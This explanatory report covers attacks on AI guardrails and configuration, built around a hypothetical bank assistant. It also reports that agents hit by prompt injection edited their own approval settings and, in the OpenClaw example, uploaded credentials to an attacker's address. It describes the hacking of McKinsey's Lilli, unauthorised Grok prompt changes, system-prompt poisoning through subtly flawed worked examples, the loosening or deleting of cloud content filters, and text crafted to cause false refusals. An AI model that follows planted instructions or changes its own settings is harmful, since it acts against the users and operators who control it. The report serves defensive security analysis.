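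Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. No injection succeeded against it in tests. The agents completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models, which are better at writing a full program in advance. Since the tests ran without any policies on tool calls, they measure only whether planted text changed the agents' plans, not how often false data led a correct plan to a bad result.

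CaMeL also treats the user's instructions as trusted. A customer's request goes directly to the privileged model even when it asks for something forbidden, so the bank still needs trained refusals, filters and the £50 limit to defend against jailbreaks.

### Whether some prompt always gets through

Vassilev, a scientist at NIST who led its taxonomy of attacks, argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. He bases this on Gregory Chaitin's later version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics.

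Let Γ be the set of prompts that a policy forbids. If prompts can have any length, Γ is infinite, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt. A checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. Vassilev's theorem is that for every checker, some true statement about Γ has no proof that the checker will accept.

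The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, the statement is true for infinitely many prompts in it. Suppose the checker accepted a proof of it for some x. A search program could then go through all prompts and proofs in order, stop at the first accepted proof and output its x. This program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down (20 bits for a million). For large n, the program is therefore much shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement that was proved, so the checker can't have accepted such a proof.

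From this Vassilev concludes that some prompt will get past any policy. NIST announced the result in those terms in June 2026, and Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* repeated it. Even on his reading, the proof shows only that such a prompt exists, not that anyone can find it easily. Vassilev points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding one, and it doesn't estimate how many attempts they would need. Anthropic's testers needed 30 hours to find the one high-risk vulnerability in the final classifier system, but the theorem is also consistent with a much shorter or longer search.

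The conclusion also doesn't follow from the theorem alone. The statements that the checker can't verify are about the length of the shortest program that produces a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. The theorem applies even to a filter that blocks every message, though no prompt gets past such a filter. The conclusion needs the further premise that a useful assistant must let some ambiguous requests through and will sometimes misjudge them. Experience with jailbreaks supports that premise well.

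Real models accept prompts of limited length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev offers a second version of the theorem for this case, and points out that in practice there are still too many prompts for any organisation to test them all.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) considers a gatekeeper who must decide from an agent's code whether to let the agent run. If a program breaks a rule such as "never perform this operation", running it will eventually reveal the violation, but no checkable set of rules can certify every safe program in advance. Pérez-Acle states that this is a worst-case result and does not give a probability of harm. His simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficult cases come mainly from adversaries and are rare otherwise.

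The difference between predicting and watching matters for the bank because its £50 limit doesn't depend on predicting what a conversation will lead to. Vassilev's conclusion is most convincing for guardrails that have to interpret language, and much less convincing for a numerical limit on an action, provided the code is correct and nobody changes the number.

His practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. He recommends that organisations employ red teams, who look for new attacks before real attackers find them, and update the guardrails against each one. He also advises limiting the damage from successful attacks and preparing to recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can spend. Help Net Security quotes a similar proposal from Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, who wants a standard set of test attacks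 to run automatically whenever a company updates a model, changes a prompt or reconfigures an agent.

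## What happens when a stored system prompt is rewritten?

When an attacker rewrites the stored system prompt, the model receives the new text as its operator's instructions. A prompt injection, by contrast, has to get the model to disregard its system prompt, and many attempts fail. Training a model to give the system prompt more weight therefore helps an attacker who can edit it. The damage depends mostly on which of the operator's protections exist only in that prompt.

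### Write access to McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey runs an internal assistant called Lilli for its more than 43,000 employees, who use it to search the firm's research and analyse documents. On 28 February 2026 the security company CodeWall used an autonomous hacking agent to attack Lilli, without giving the agent a login. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that within two hours the agent could read and write to the whole production database. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used about $20 worth of tokens.

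The agent found public documentation for over 200 endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests), 22 of which required no login. One of these saved employees' search queries to the database. Its code handled submitted values safely but copied field names straight into a database command, so a caller could change the command by changing a name. This flaw is a form of SQL injection, which programmers have known about since the 1990s, and the agent could use it without tricking the model.

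According to CodeWall, the same database held Lilli's system prompts, and the agent found 95 configurations across 12 types of model. CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten the prompts, but it doesn't claim that its agent rewrote any. It says the agent did only what was needed to confirm each flaw and its impact.

Even the evidence of access comes largely from CodeWall itself. D'Angelo (2026), in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, points out that CodeWall didn't publish its exact requests, so outsiders can't check every step or every count. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, finds the flaw credible but objects that CodeWall doesn't clearly distinguish between data the agent could reach, data it opened and data it took away. The evidence for write access to the prompts is especially weak. An endpoint that saves searches needs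 permission to write to one table. CodeWall asserts that the same permission extended to the prompts, but doesn't show that it did.

Some later writers claim more than CodeWall did. Jon Iwry, in Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), refers to 95 writable system prompts. CodeWall's 95 items include model settings as well as prompts, and its post lists them under the heading "Beyond the Database".

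CodeWall sells automated attack testing, so it gains from a dramatic story. Price told the Financial Times that he was its only employee (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*). He also told The Stack that McKinsey's staff proofread and amended the post before publication. If so, McKinsey at least had a chance to object to the claims about the prompts.

CodeWall says it alerted McKinsey on 1 March and that McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints the next day. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), dated 11 March, confirms a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. It adds that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

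The statement doesn't mention the prompts. Lilli had been running for over two years, and an investigation into who read client data may not show whether anyone edited a prompt in that time. If McKinsey kept approved copies of the prompts, it could check by comparing them with the live ones.

### Would an edit have left a trail?

CodeWall warns that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reported a similar claim. Kiledjian calls the claim too absolute, because whether a change is traceable depends on the company's database auditing, version history and anomaly detection. An edit made through a flaw like Lilli's could show up in several records.

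| Record | What it could show | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Web server log | Time and source address of the request | It often omits the body of the request, where the altered command is |
| Database error log | Failed commands from earlier attempts | A successful edit causes no error |
| Transaction log, kept for recovery after a crash | The changed row | The database may discard it within days |
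| Audit log | The command, its time and the database account | Many companies never switch it on |
| Version history | The old and new text | An edit made directly in the database may bypass it |

CodeWall's agent probably left entries in the first two, since it made 15 attempts and learned from the error message each one produced. An audit log would list the edit under the application's own database account, because the command arrived through the application. An investigator would then have to match the time of the edit against the web server log to find where the request came from.

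Suppose the bank keeps its system prompt in a database, and its administration tool saves a copy whenever staff change the text. An intruder who edits the database row directly creates no new copy, but the live prompt will differ from the last saved version, and anybody who compares the two will find the change. The bank could instead have the database save the old text on every edit, which would record the intruder's edit too. That works only if the account the intruder is using can't delete the history.

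CodeWall is right that some common alarms would miss the edit, since it changes no file on the server and starts no new process. CodeWall also says that prompts rarely have version history or integrity monitoring, which is more believable than "no log trail" and is a problem companies can fix.

### Grok's prompt in 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has reported unauthorised changes to the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. In February 2025, Grok briefly suppressed sources saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee. In a post that he later deleted, quoted by the independent AI researcher Simon Willison, he wrote that the employee had thought the prompt change would help and hadn't asked anyone to confirm it.

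The second change came on 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI says the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa whatever people asked. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that when someone wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary, Grok discussed those claims and an anti-apartheid song. The article also reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours and that many of the replies were deleted.

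Late on 15 May, xAI said it had reversed the change, and that whoever made it had circumvented the code review for prompts. It promised three controls:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports.

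An update to Grok tested these controls within two months. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI changed code that fed instructions to Grok, which then posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed instructions in outdated code, including one not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and one to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The update was active for 16 hours, according to xAI's posts as reported by the television station KEYT. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI paused Grok's public replies that evening and removed the old code. Since xAI did not call the update unauthorised, this was a misconfiguration and not tampering.

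In July, xAI did not keep its promise to publish the prompts. Willison found that the line about political correctness had never appeared in the version on GitHub. Two days earlier, he had searched that version for the cause and picked out different lines. Outsiders who relied on GitHub were therefore examining the wrong text. Willison noted that xAI copied its prompts there by hand and called the process "clearly not adequate".

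The monitoring was also slow. xAI says it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, but if the update ran for 16 hours, it stayed active until about 3 p.m. It is less clear whether the new review checks failed. Reviewers may have approved the update, or the old instructions may have come in through code that the checks didn't cover.

xAI continued to publish its prompts after the incident. A week later, it changed them to stop Grok from searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and shared the new text. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from November, says that xAI regularly releases the full system prompts for its Grok products. The prompts in use could still differ from the published ones.

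An offensive answer is not always evidence of a changed system prompt. X investigated racist posts by Grok in March 2026, and the AI-generated summary in OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) described the posts as responses to users' prompts.

The May change was easy to notice because it affected so many unrelated answers. Someone who wants to profit from a rewrite has reason to make it less noticeable. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes Haiou, a jailbreak bundle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex that also rewrites the agent's trusted instructions to insert advertisements for another company's AI service.

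### Guo and Cai's experiments

In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Guo and Cai (2025) tested rewritten prompts more systematically. They assume an attacker who can change anything in the system prompt but can't alter the model or control what later users write. This attacker might exploit a flaw in the application or one of its libraries, or intercept traffic between the application and the model. Guo and Cai also include applications that ship with a malicious prompt, which isn't configuration tampering because nobody's settings are changed.

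Guo and Cai distinguish two aims an attacker may have. The first is to degrade the answers to legitimate requests, for example by making an email classifier miss spam. The second is to produce harmful answers to innocent requests, such as a phishing link for somebody looking for a dentist. Guo and Cai tested only methods for the first aim, so their experiments provide no evidence about the second.

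The tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1. These models rated the emotion in sentences, classified emails as spam, looked for vulnerabilities in code, judged logical arguments and compared decimal numbers. Newer models have since surpassed all five.

Plain instructions, such as one to lower every score, were highly effective on every model and task. Guo and Cai attribute this to the instructions being clear and breaking no rules, so the models' training does not lead them to refuse. The result therefore does not show that an instruction to help with something dangerous would work as well, because models are trained to refuse such requests.

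Planting wrong answers in the prompt's worked examples had a narrower effect, mostly on requests that resembled the examples. It worked better when the model could see earlier parts of the conversation, particularly if the attacker had begun the conversation with a few chosen questions.

The least obvious method used worked examples with correct answers but faulty reasoning. An example might correctly conclude that 9.8 is greater than 9.7 by comparing 8 and 7 as whole numbers. The same procedure would wrongly make 7.18 greater than 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8. A reviewer who checked only the answers in the prompt would find nothing wrong. The method was usually effective on GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. It was moderately effective on the large reasoning models, which sometimes detected the contradiction, and not very effective on the smaller DeepSeek-R1. Guo and Cai suspect that the smaller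 model often couldn't follow the faulty examples.

Users could do little to protect themselves. On DeepSeek-V3, asking the model to think step by step didn't prevent the errors. Writing out the correct steps in detail prevented them for decimals, but a user who can do that has little need for the model. In the code task, the model was still badly misled even with hints about the kinds of vulnerability to look for.

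Guo and Cai grade each combination as highly, partly or not effective but give no success rates or sample sizes, so their results can't be compared with the attack success rates that other researchers report for jailbreaks. They also claim in the abstract that a poisoned prompt weakens systems that look up documents before answering, but they describe no test of this in the experiments section.

### Measuring the harm from a rewrite

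Guo and Cai's formal definition has a related problem. Let s be the original system prompt, s′ the altered one, and f(s, x) the model's reply to a user's prompt x. They call a change system prompt poisoning if there is a non-empty set X of user prompts such that

f(s′, x) ≠ f(s, x) for every x in X.

X can contain a single prompt. If the bank corrects a spelling mistake in its system prompt and one customer's greeting changes from "Hello" to "Hi", the correction meets the definition of poisoning. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so even an unchanged system prompt can count as poisoned. Guo and Cai note that a larger X means a more general attack, but they set no minimum size.

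A stricter definition would compare rates. The bank first chooses n test prompts that represent what customers ask, and decides what counts as a bad reply, such as a wrong answer or an improper refund. Let b(s, x) be the probability of a bad reply to x under system prompt s. The average rate of bad replies is

R(s) = (1/n) × [b(s, x₁) + … + b(s, xₙ)],

and the effect of the rewrite is D = R(s′) − R(s). A rewrite counts as harmful if D is larger than a margin that the bank set before the test, and if the test is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

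Suppose the margin is one percentage point, and the bank runs 400 test prompts under each version. The original produces 8 bad replies (2%) and the altered version produces 24 (6%). D is then about 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 6.7 if the bank treats the two runs as independent. The rewrite counts as harmful because the whole interval is above the margin. With only 100 prompts and the same percentages, the interval would include zero. Correcting a spelling mistake should leave D close to zero. Random variation in wording affects both rates alike.

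An average can hide a targeted change. An intruder might tell the bank's assistant to recommend a fraudulent investment to anyone who mentions an inheritance. If inheritances come up in one conversation in 2,000, D is at most 0.05 percentage points, although those customers could lose their savings. The bank can test sensitive subjects separately, but it can't anticipate every subject an intruder might choose. Comparing the stored text with an approved copy would reveal the edit whatever its subject, so D is useful for measuring the damage but not for detecting tampering.

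### What a rewritten prompt leaves standing

An intruder who rewrites the bank's system prompt can remove or reverse anything the bank wrote there, but the bank enforces some of the same rules elsewhere.

| Instruction that the intruder removes or reverses | Likely effect | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only fees on the published list | The assistant grants other refunds | The £50 limit, and a person's consent above £30 |
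| Discuss only the bank's products | It answers questions on other subjects | Trained refusals and content filters |
| Keep quiet about other people's accounts | Little | The account tool reads only the logged-in customer's account |
| Give balanced information about products | It steers customers towards bad choices | Possibly nothing |

CodeWall warns that someone who removed Lilli's safety instructions could make it ignore access controls. That is true only if the access controls were themselves instructions to the model. If ordinary code checks who may open a document, rewriting the system prompt can't change the result.

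Trained refusals also survive a rewrite, though how much they protect depends on the model. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a new system prompt could fully explain Grok's behaviour in July 2025, because a similar edit wouldn't push other companies' models into racism. Willison replied that even if the prompt was responsible, its effect suggested that xAI took a looser approach to safety. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", CBS News reported. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest that removing safety instructions can weaken protection somewhat even on a model with stronger training.

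Content filters keep working after a rewrite, but they detect only particular kinds of content. A filter that masks card numbers won't stop the assistant from revealing a client's takeover plans if the altered prompt tells it to work them into its replies. A filter for threats and fraud won't catch a slightly wrong assumption in a financial model. Rewriting the prompt is therefore a poor way to get weapon instructions out of a well-protected model, but it works well for giving bad advice to people who trust their employer's own tool.

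All of this assumes that the intruder can't change the other guardrails. D'Angelo warns that companies may also store routing rules, retrieval settings and access-control data as editable rows in a database, where one account might be able to change them as easily as the prompt.

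## What happens when a content filter is removed, loosened or made too strict?

Loosening a content filter lets more harmful requests reach the model and more harmful replies reach the user. It doesn't change the text of those requests, the system prompt or the model's trained refusals. An intruder can also make the filter so strict that honest customers can't use the assistant. How much the intruder can change depends partly on the cloud company, because each company decides which filter settings its customers may change.

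### Guardrails on Amazon Bedrock

On Bedrock, a guardrail is a stored record that combines several kinds of check. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) lists content filters, denied topics, word filters, filters for sensitive information such as account numbers, and contextual grounding checks, which test whether the source documents support a reply. The customer chooses a filter strength, from none to high, for each category of harmful content.

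A guardrail affects only the requests it is attached to. The bank's application can specify a guardrail and its version in each call, or an agent's stored record can specify them. With the first method, anyone who can edit the application can leave the guardrail out, unless the bank uses the access condition that makes Bedrock reject calls without it. AWS introduced that condition in March 2025.

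The effect of an edit also depends on which version of the guardrail the application uses. Administrators can edit a guardrail's working draft and save numbered versions that nobody can edit afterwards. An intruder's edit to the draft affects live conversations if the bank's application uses the draft. If the application uses version 3, those conversations don't change, and the intruder must also get the application to use a different version.

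The security company XM Cyber warned in The Hacker News (2026) that someone with permission to update a guardrail could lower its thresholds or remove its topic restrictions. The article doesn't mention versions, so the warning applies mainly to applications that use the draft. Some probably do, since Trend Micro's *Ensure Guardrails Are Associated with All Active Bedrock Agents*, a guide to repairing unprotected agents, attaches the draft of a new guardrail in its example.

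XM Cyber describes its own research, not an incident. No company or investigator appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious change to a hosted content filter. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft alleged only that the group bypassed the filters. Some cases may have gone unnoticed or unreported, because such a change can look like ordinary administration and a company that finds one may prefer not to disclose it.

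Since April 2026, AWS customers have also been able to enforce one guardrail across an organisation. An administrator picks a numbered version in the organisation's main account, and Bedrock applies it to every model call from the other accounts. If an account and an application also have their own guardrails, Bedrock applies all three, and the strictest setting takes precedence. An intruder who controls only the account that runs the bank's assistant could therefore delete the assistant's own guardrail, but the organisation's guardrail would still apply.

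Applications and administrators can both weaken this arrangement without editing the guardrail. If the enforcement policy checks only the parts of a prompt that an application has tagged, the application can leave harmful text untagged. AWS advises customers who worry about this to ignore the tags, but the sample policy in its January 2026 preview documentation uses them. Administrators can also exempt particular models from enforcement, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*. If someone exempts the bank's model, the guardrail still matches its approved copy but no longer applies to the assistant.

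### Deleting a guardrail

Numbered versions protect a guardrail from edits but not from deletion. According to AWS's *Delete your guardrail*, deleting a guardrail removes all its versions, and customers should detach it from their applications first. By default, AWS refuses to delete a guardrail that an account or organisation enforces, so an intruder would first have to remove the enforcement, which requires a separate permission.

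Deleting an ordinary guardrail without first detaching it might leave the application running without a filter or stop it from working. Trend Micro claims that a Bedrock agent "silently loses" its filtering, because the agent's record still names the deleted guardrail. The company's evidence is that looking up the guardrail returns a "not found" error, which confirms the deletion but doesn't show how a running agent handles the next message.

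For direct calls to a model, the limited evidence suggests the opposite. In *Issues with specifying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a discussion on GitHub, a user quotes an error, apparently from Bedrock, indicating that the requested guardrail or version does not exist. If Bedrock always responds this way, deleting the guardrail would take the bank's assistant offline instead of leaving it unprotected. The danger would then be that an engineer, hurrying to get the assistant working again, removes the guardrail's name from the calls.

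The bank can answer the question for its own setup by deleting an agent's guardrail in a test account and then sending the agent a harmless phrase that the guardrail used to block.

### Azure OpenAI and the Gemini API

Microsoft gives customers less freedom to remove filters. Azure OpenAI rates harmful content as low, medium or high in severity, and customers choose the level at which blocking starts. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* says all customers can change this level, but they need approval to turn the filters partly or fully off, or to have harmful content labelled without being blocked.

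An intruder with administrator access to the bank's Azure account could therefore let through content of low and medium severity, but not high. If the bank already had approval to switch the filters off, the intruder could also switch them off. Any customer can turn off jailbreak detection without approval. Microsoft's documentation listed it as off by default in October 2024 and on by default by February 2025.

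Azure stores a filter configuration separately from the deployments that use it, according to Microsoft's *Content filters*. An intruder could loosen the approved configuration or switch the bank's deployment to a looser one. To detect both changes, the bank has to check the settings in the approved configuration and which configuration each deployment uses.

In Google's Gemini API, customers send the filter thresholds with each request. They can relax or turn off the filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, but Google always blocks certain other material, such as content that endangers children. A bank using this service would keep the thresholds in its own code or configuration files, so an intruder would need write access to those, rather than to a Google console, to change them.

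AWS's *Set up permissions* also describes a call that checks text without a stored guardrail. An intruder then has no guardrail to delete, but the bank also can't write an access policy that requires a particular one.

| Service | Where the filter settings are | What the customer's administrator can remove | What the customer can't switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | A stored guardrail, attached to requests or enforced centrally | The whole guardrail, after lifting any enforcement | No part of the guardrail, though trained refusals remain |
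| Azure OpenAI | A stored configuration, attached to deployments | Blocking of low- and medium-severity content, and jailbreak detection | Blocking of high-severity content, unless Microsoft approves |
| Gemini API | The customer's request | Filters in the four adjustable categories | Google's blocks on material such as content that endangers children |

The names of the settings can mislead whoever reviews a change. "High" is the strictest filter strength on Bedrock, but on Azure a threshold of "high" blocks only the most severe content and is the loosest setting available without approval. A reviewer used to one service could easily approve a change on the other that does the opposite of what they expect.

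### How much more gets through

An example with invented numbers shows how loosening a filter can lead to more harmful answers. Suppose people send the bank's assistant 1,000 harmful requests. The filter stops 90% of them, and the model refuses 80% of the remaining 100, so 20 requests (2%) get a harmful answer. An intruder then loosens the filter until it stops only 40%. The model receives 600 requests and refuses 480, so 120 (12%) get a harmful answer. If the intruder deleted the filter, 200 (20%) would.

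In general, if the filter stops a share f of harmful requests and the model refuses a share r of those that reach it, the share that ends in a harmful answer is

h = (1 − f) × (1 − r).

As long as r stays the same, loosening the filter from 90% to 40% multiplies h by 0.6/0.1, or six. For a model that refuses 99% of the requests it receives, harmful answers would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Stronger trained refusals keep the total low but don't change the proportional increase.

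This calculation assumes that the filter and the model fail independently. In the example, the looser filter lets through 500 requests it used to stop, and the 12% figure is right only if the model refuses 80% of those too. The model may refuse more, because requests that are easy for a filter to detect are often easy for the model to detect as well. If it refused 96% of the extra 500, they would add only 20 harmful answers, bringing the total to 4%.

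The model may also do worse. Suppose its developer relied on the filter for the obvious cases and trained the model mainly on the difficult ones. If the model then refused only half of the extra 500, the total would be 27%. Without an assumption about how many of those requests the model would refuse, the total could be from 2% to 52%. The bank can narrow this range by switching off the filter in a test system and measuring how often the model refuses.

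Loosening the filter also saves an attacker work, since a harmful answer takes 50 attempts on average at a 2% success rate and about 8 at 12%. If we again assume that stealing an administrator's login takes as much work as 1,900 attempts, tampering takes less work for anyone who wants at least 46 harmful answers.

### An experiment with 48 settings

In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) measured how much the settings around a fixed model matter, using Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Abdulkadir tested 48 configurations, pairing every on/off combination of four safety instructions in the system prompt with each of three filter settings. Each configuration received 50 requests for malicious code, 50 well-known jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless prompts.

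The attack success rate ranged from 38% to 60% for malicious code and from 88% to 100% for the jailbreaks. Averaged over the safety instructions, the malicious-code rate was 50% without a filter, 47% with a threshold of 0.8 and 44% with a threshold of 0.5. For the jailbreaks, the averages were 98%, 92% and 90%, respectively. Abdulkadir calls the 0.8 setting "strict" and the 0.5 setting "mild", although the lower threshold blocks more.

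These results support the view that settings can change a system's safety while the model stays the same, but the averages differ much less than in the worked example. Some of the individual differences are probably chance. For instance, without safety instructions, the malicious-code rate was 38% at a threshold of 0.8 and 44% at 0.5. A filter set to 0.5 blocks everything it would block at 0.8, so the higher rate at 0.5 presumably comes from random variation in the model's replies.

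The scoring has a more serious problem. Abdulkadir acknowledges that the same classifier both filtered the replies and decided whether an attack had succeeded. It scored each reply together with the prompt, so it could rate an exchange as harmful even after the filter had replaced the reply with a refusal. If the cut-off for counting an attack as successful was also 0.5, which Abdulkadir doesn't specify, every "success" under the 0.5 filter was a case in which the user received only a refusal. The filter's true effect could therefore be much larger than reported.

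The experiment also provides little evidence of how much the filter hinders honest users. Abdulkadir treats the share of harmless prompts with a harmful rating as a rough measure of excessive refusal, but on average that share fell when the filter blocked more. A measure of excessive refusal should have stayed level or risen.

### Blocking legitimate users

A false alarm is a harmless message that the filter blocks. An attacker who causes enough false alarms creates a denial of service, in which legitimate users can't use the system. At the bank, an intruder could lower the filter's threshold from 0.8 to almost 0, so that it blocks nearly every message. A more selective intruder might add "unrecognised payments" to the blocked topics. Fraud victims then couldn't report the fraud through the assistant, but the rest of the service would look normal.

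Combining several guardrails makes it easier to block legitimate customers. In Bedrock the strictest setting takes precedence, so an intruder needs to tighten only one guardrail to block them, but has to loosen every guardrail to let harmful content through. An incorrect guardrail address in an organisation's policy can also cause an outage. AWS warns that if the policy points to a guardrail that doesn't exist, Bedrock won't enforce the safeguards and the affected accounts won't be able to use the models.

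A well-meant restriction can have a similar effect. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Safeguarding AWS AI Services* lists the permission to apply a guardrail as sensitive and describes it as letting users set or modify a model's boundaries. But according to AWS, every role that calls a model under an organisation's enforced guardrail needs this permission, so a security team that withdrew it from ordinary applications would probably stop them from working. Monitoring also has to cover tightening as well as removal and loosening, which are the focus of Elastic's published log rule, *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened*.

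An attacker can also trigger false alarms without changing the filter's settings. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first released in 2024) examines software that combines the user's input with a prompt template stored in a configuration file. In the main scenario, the attacker gains write access to that file through a software flaw, or persuades the user to install an altered template. The altered template contains a short piece of text that the safeguard misclassifies as a dangerous request, so the service rejects the user's harmless question.

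Zhang and colleagues searched for such text automatically by changing or deleting words and keeping the versions that caused the most false alarms. They also favoured short text that didn't look obviously harmful. They tested the results on general questions, programming tasks, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. The table gives the results for text added at the end of the prompt.

| Safeguard | What the attacker could use to develop the text | Harmless requests blocked |
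|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model | The filter's weights | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | The filter's answers | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5's trained refusals | The model's answers | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o's trained refusals | The model's answers | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o's trained refusals | Llama Guard 3's weights only | 0.7% |

The attack worked best on short prompts, so a bank whose customers mostly ask brief questions would be more exposed. Newer filters weren't safer. Inserting the text at a random position blocked 53.5% of requests on the first Llama Guard and 83.5% on the third. One possible reason is that developers had concentrated on catching harmful requests and paid less attention to deliberately triggered false alarms.

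GPT-4o resisted much better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because it reasons step by step, but GPT-4o isn't trained to reason at length before answering. It may instead have understood the odd text better, or the search may have had less information to work with. The gap between 98.8% and 85.1% on Llama Guard 3 shows that access to the weights helps.

Zhang and colleagues tested two technical defences, and both did more harm than good. One makes random changes to the prompt, and the other adds text designed to counteract the attack. Both reduced the false alarms an attacker could cause, but the filter then caught less than 30% of unsafe requests and flagged more than 10% of safe ones even without an attack.

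Newer models have replaced those in the study, so its percentages don't describe current products. The later tests by Hong and colleagues didn't cover altered templates, but their basic word filters blocked many harmless requests. This suggests that an intruder who can change the filter itself could block harmless requests without specially optimised text.

Zhang and colleagues recommend guarding against altered templates with ordinary protection against software flaws and phishing, and manually checking the whole path from template to model when many requests fail. At the bank, that check should include comparing the template with an approved copy. An engineer who looked only at the filter would find its settings unchanged and might loosen it so that customers' requests get through. The altered template would then still be in place, and the bank would have a weaker filter.

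## Can a prompt injection change an agent's own settings?

A prompt injection can change an agent's settings if the agent has write access to them and the program running it accepts the new values. Suppose a developer at the bank asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the assistant's code, and the agent reads a bug report in which an outsider has planted an instruction. The agent follows the instruction and edits a settings file so that it can run commands without her approval.

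With that edit, the prompt injection also became configuration tampering, the kind described in MITRE ATLAS's entry on modified agent configuration. The outsider didn't need a login because the agent used the developer's access. The agent's session history should contain the planted text, but any history kept for the file shows the edit under the developer's name. The edit stays in the file even if the bug report is deleted.

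The attack succeeds only if the model follows the planted text, the edit reaches the file, and the program loads the new value without requiring anyone's approval. Defences against prompt injection make the model less likely to follow the text, but an attacker can still succeed through repeated attempts. If each planted text has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, 200 of them have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If each success affected only one session, about two sessions would be compromised on average, but a changed setting affects every later session until somebody restores the old value.

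### Instruction files and enforced settings

Many agents start a session by reading instruction files, often with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Such a file might tell the agent to ask before deleting anything. The model receives this as text and may ignore it. The surrounding program enforces permissions and approval settings, so the model can't ignore those in the same way.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 38 of them, the model ignored an instruction. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the model's input when the software shortened a long session, which a model that follows instructions better wouldn't fix.

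A setting that one program enforces can have no effect in another. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that adds an ability to an agent, and its author can list the tools the skill may use. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that Claude Code applies this list when it authorises tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, doesn't read it. A team that reviews a skill in Claude Code and then runs it in an agent built with the kit may wrongly assume that the list still restricts the skill's tools.

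Instruction files are weak guardrails, but attackers can still gain a lot by changing them. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on its owner's computer and can use email, payment services and files. They tried to plant text in the files that describe the agent's character, its owner and its rules. The agent accepted 65% to 96% of these changes, depending on the model. In one case, the planted text named an attacker's web address as the owner's backup location, and the agent later uploaded credentials there when asked for a backup.

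When Wang and colleagues planted the text themselves, harmful requests in a later session succeeded 61% to 93% of the time, compared with 10% to 37% without planted text. They also added safety rules to AGENTS.md, such as confirming before acting on outside systems. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, this reduced the average success rate of attacks using planted material from 88% to 60%.

An unauthorised edit to AGENTS.md counts here as configuration tampering because the file contains rules, even though the model may not follow them. A false fact planted in the agent's memory doesn't count, because it isn't a rule.

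### Three published vulnerabilities

Three entries in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue of security flaws, describe different ways of getting unauthorised settings into a coding agent. The vendors have since fixed all three flaws.

| | CVE-2025-59536, Claude Code | CVE-2026-21852, Claude Code | CVE-2025-53773, GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it begins | Malicious project file | Malicious project file | Prompt injection |
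| Access the attacker needs | A project that the victim opens | A project that the victim opens | Content that Copilot reads while the victim is using it |
| Setting | Automatic commands and approval of tool servers (accounts differ) | Address for requests to the model | Approval setting |
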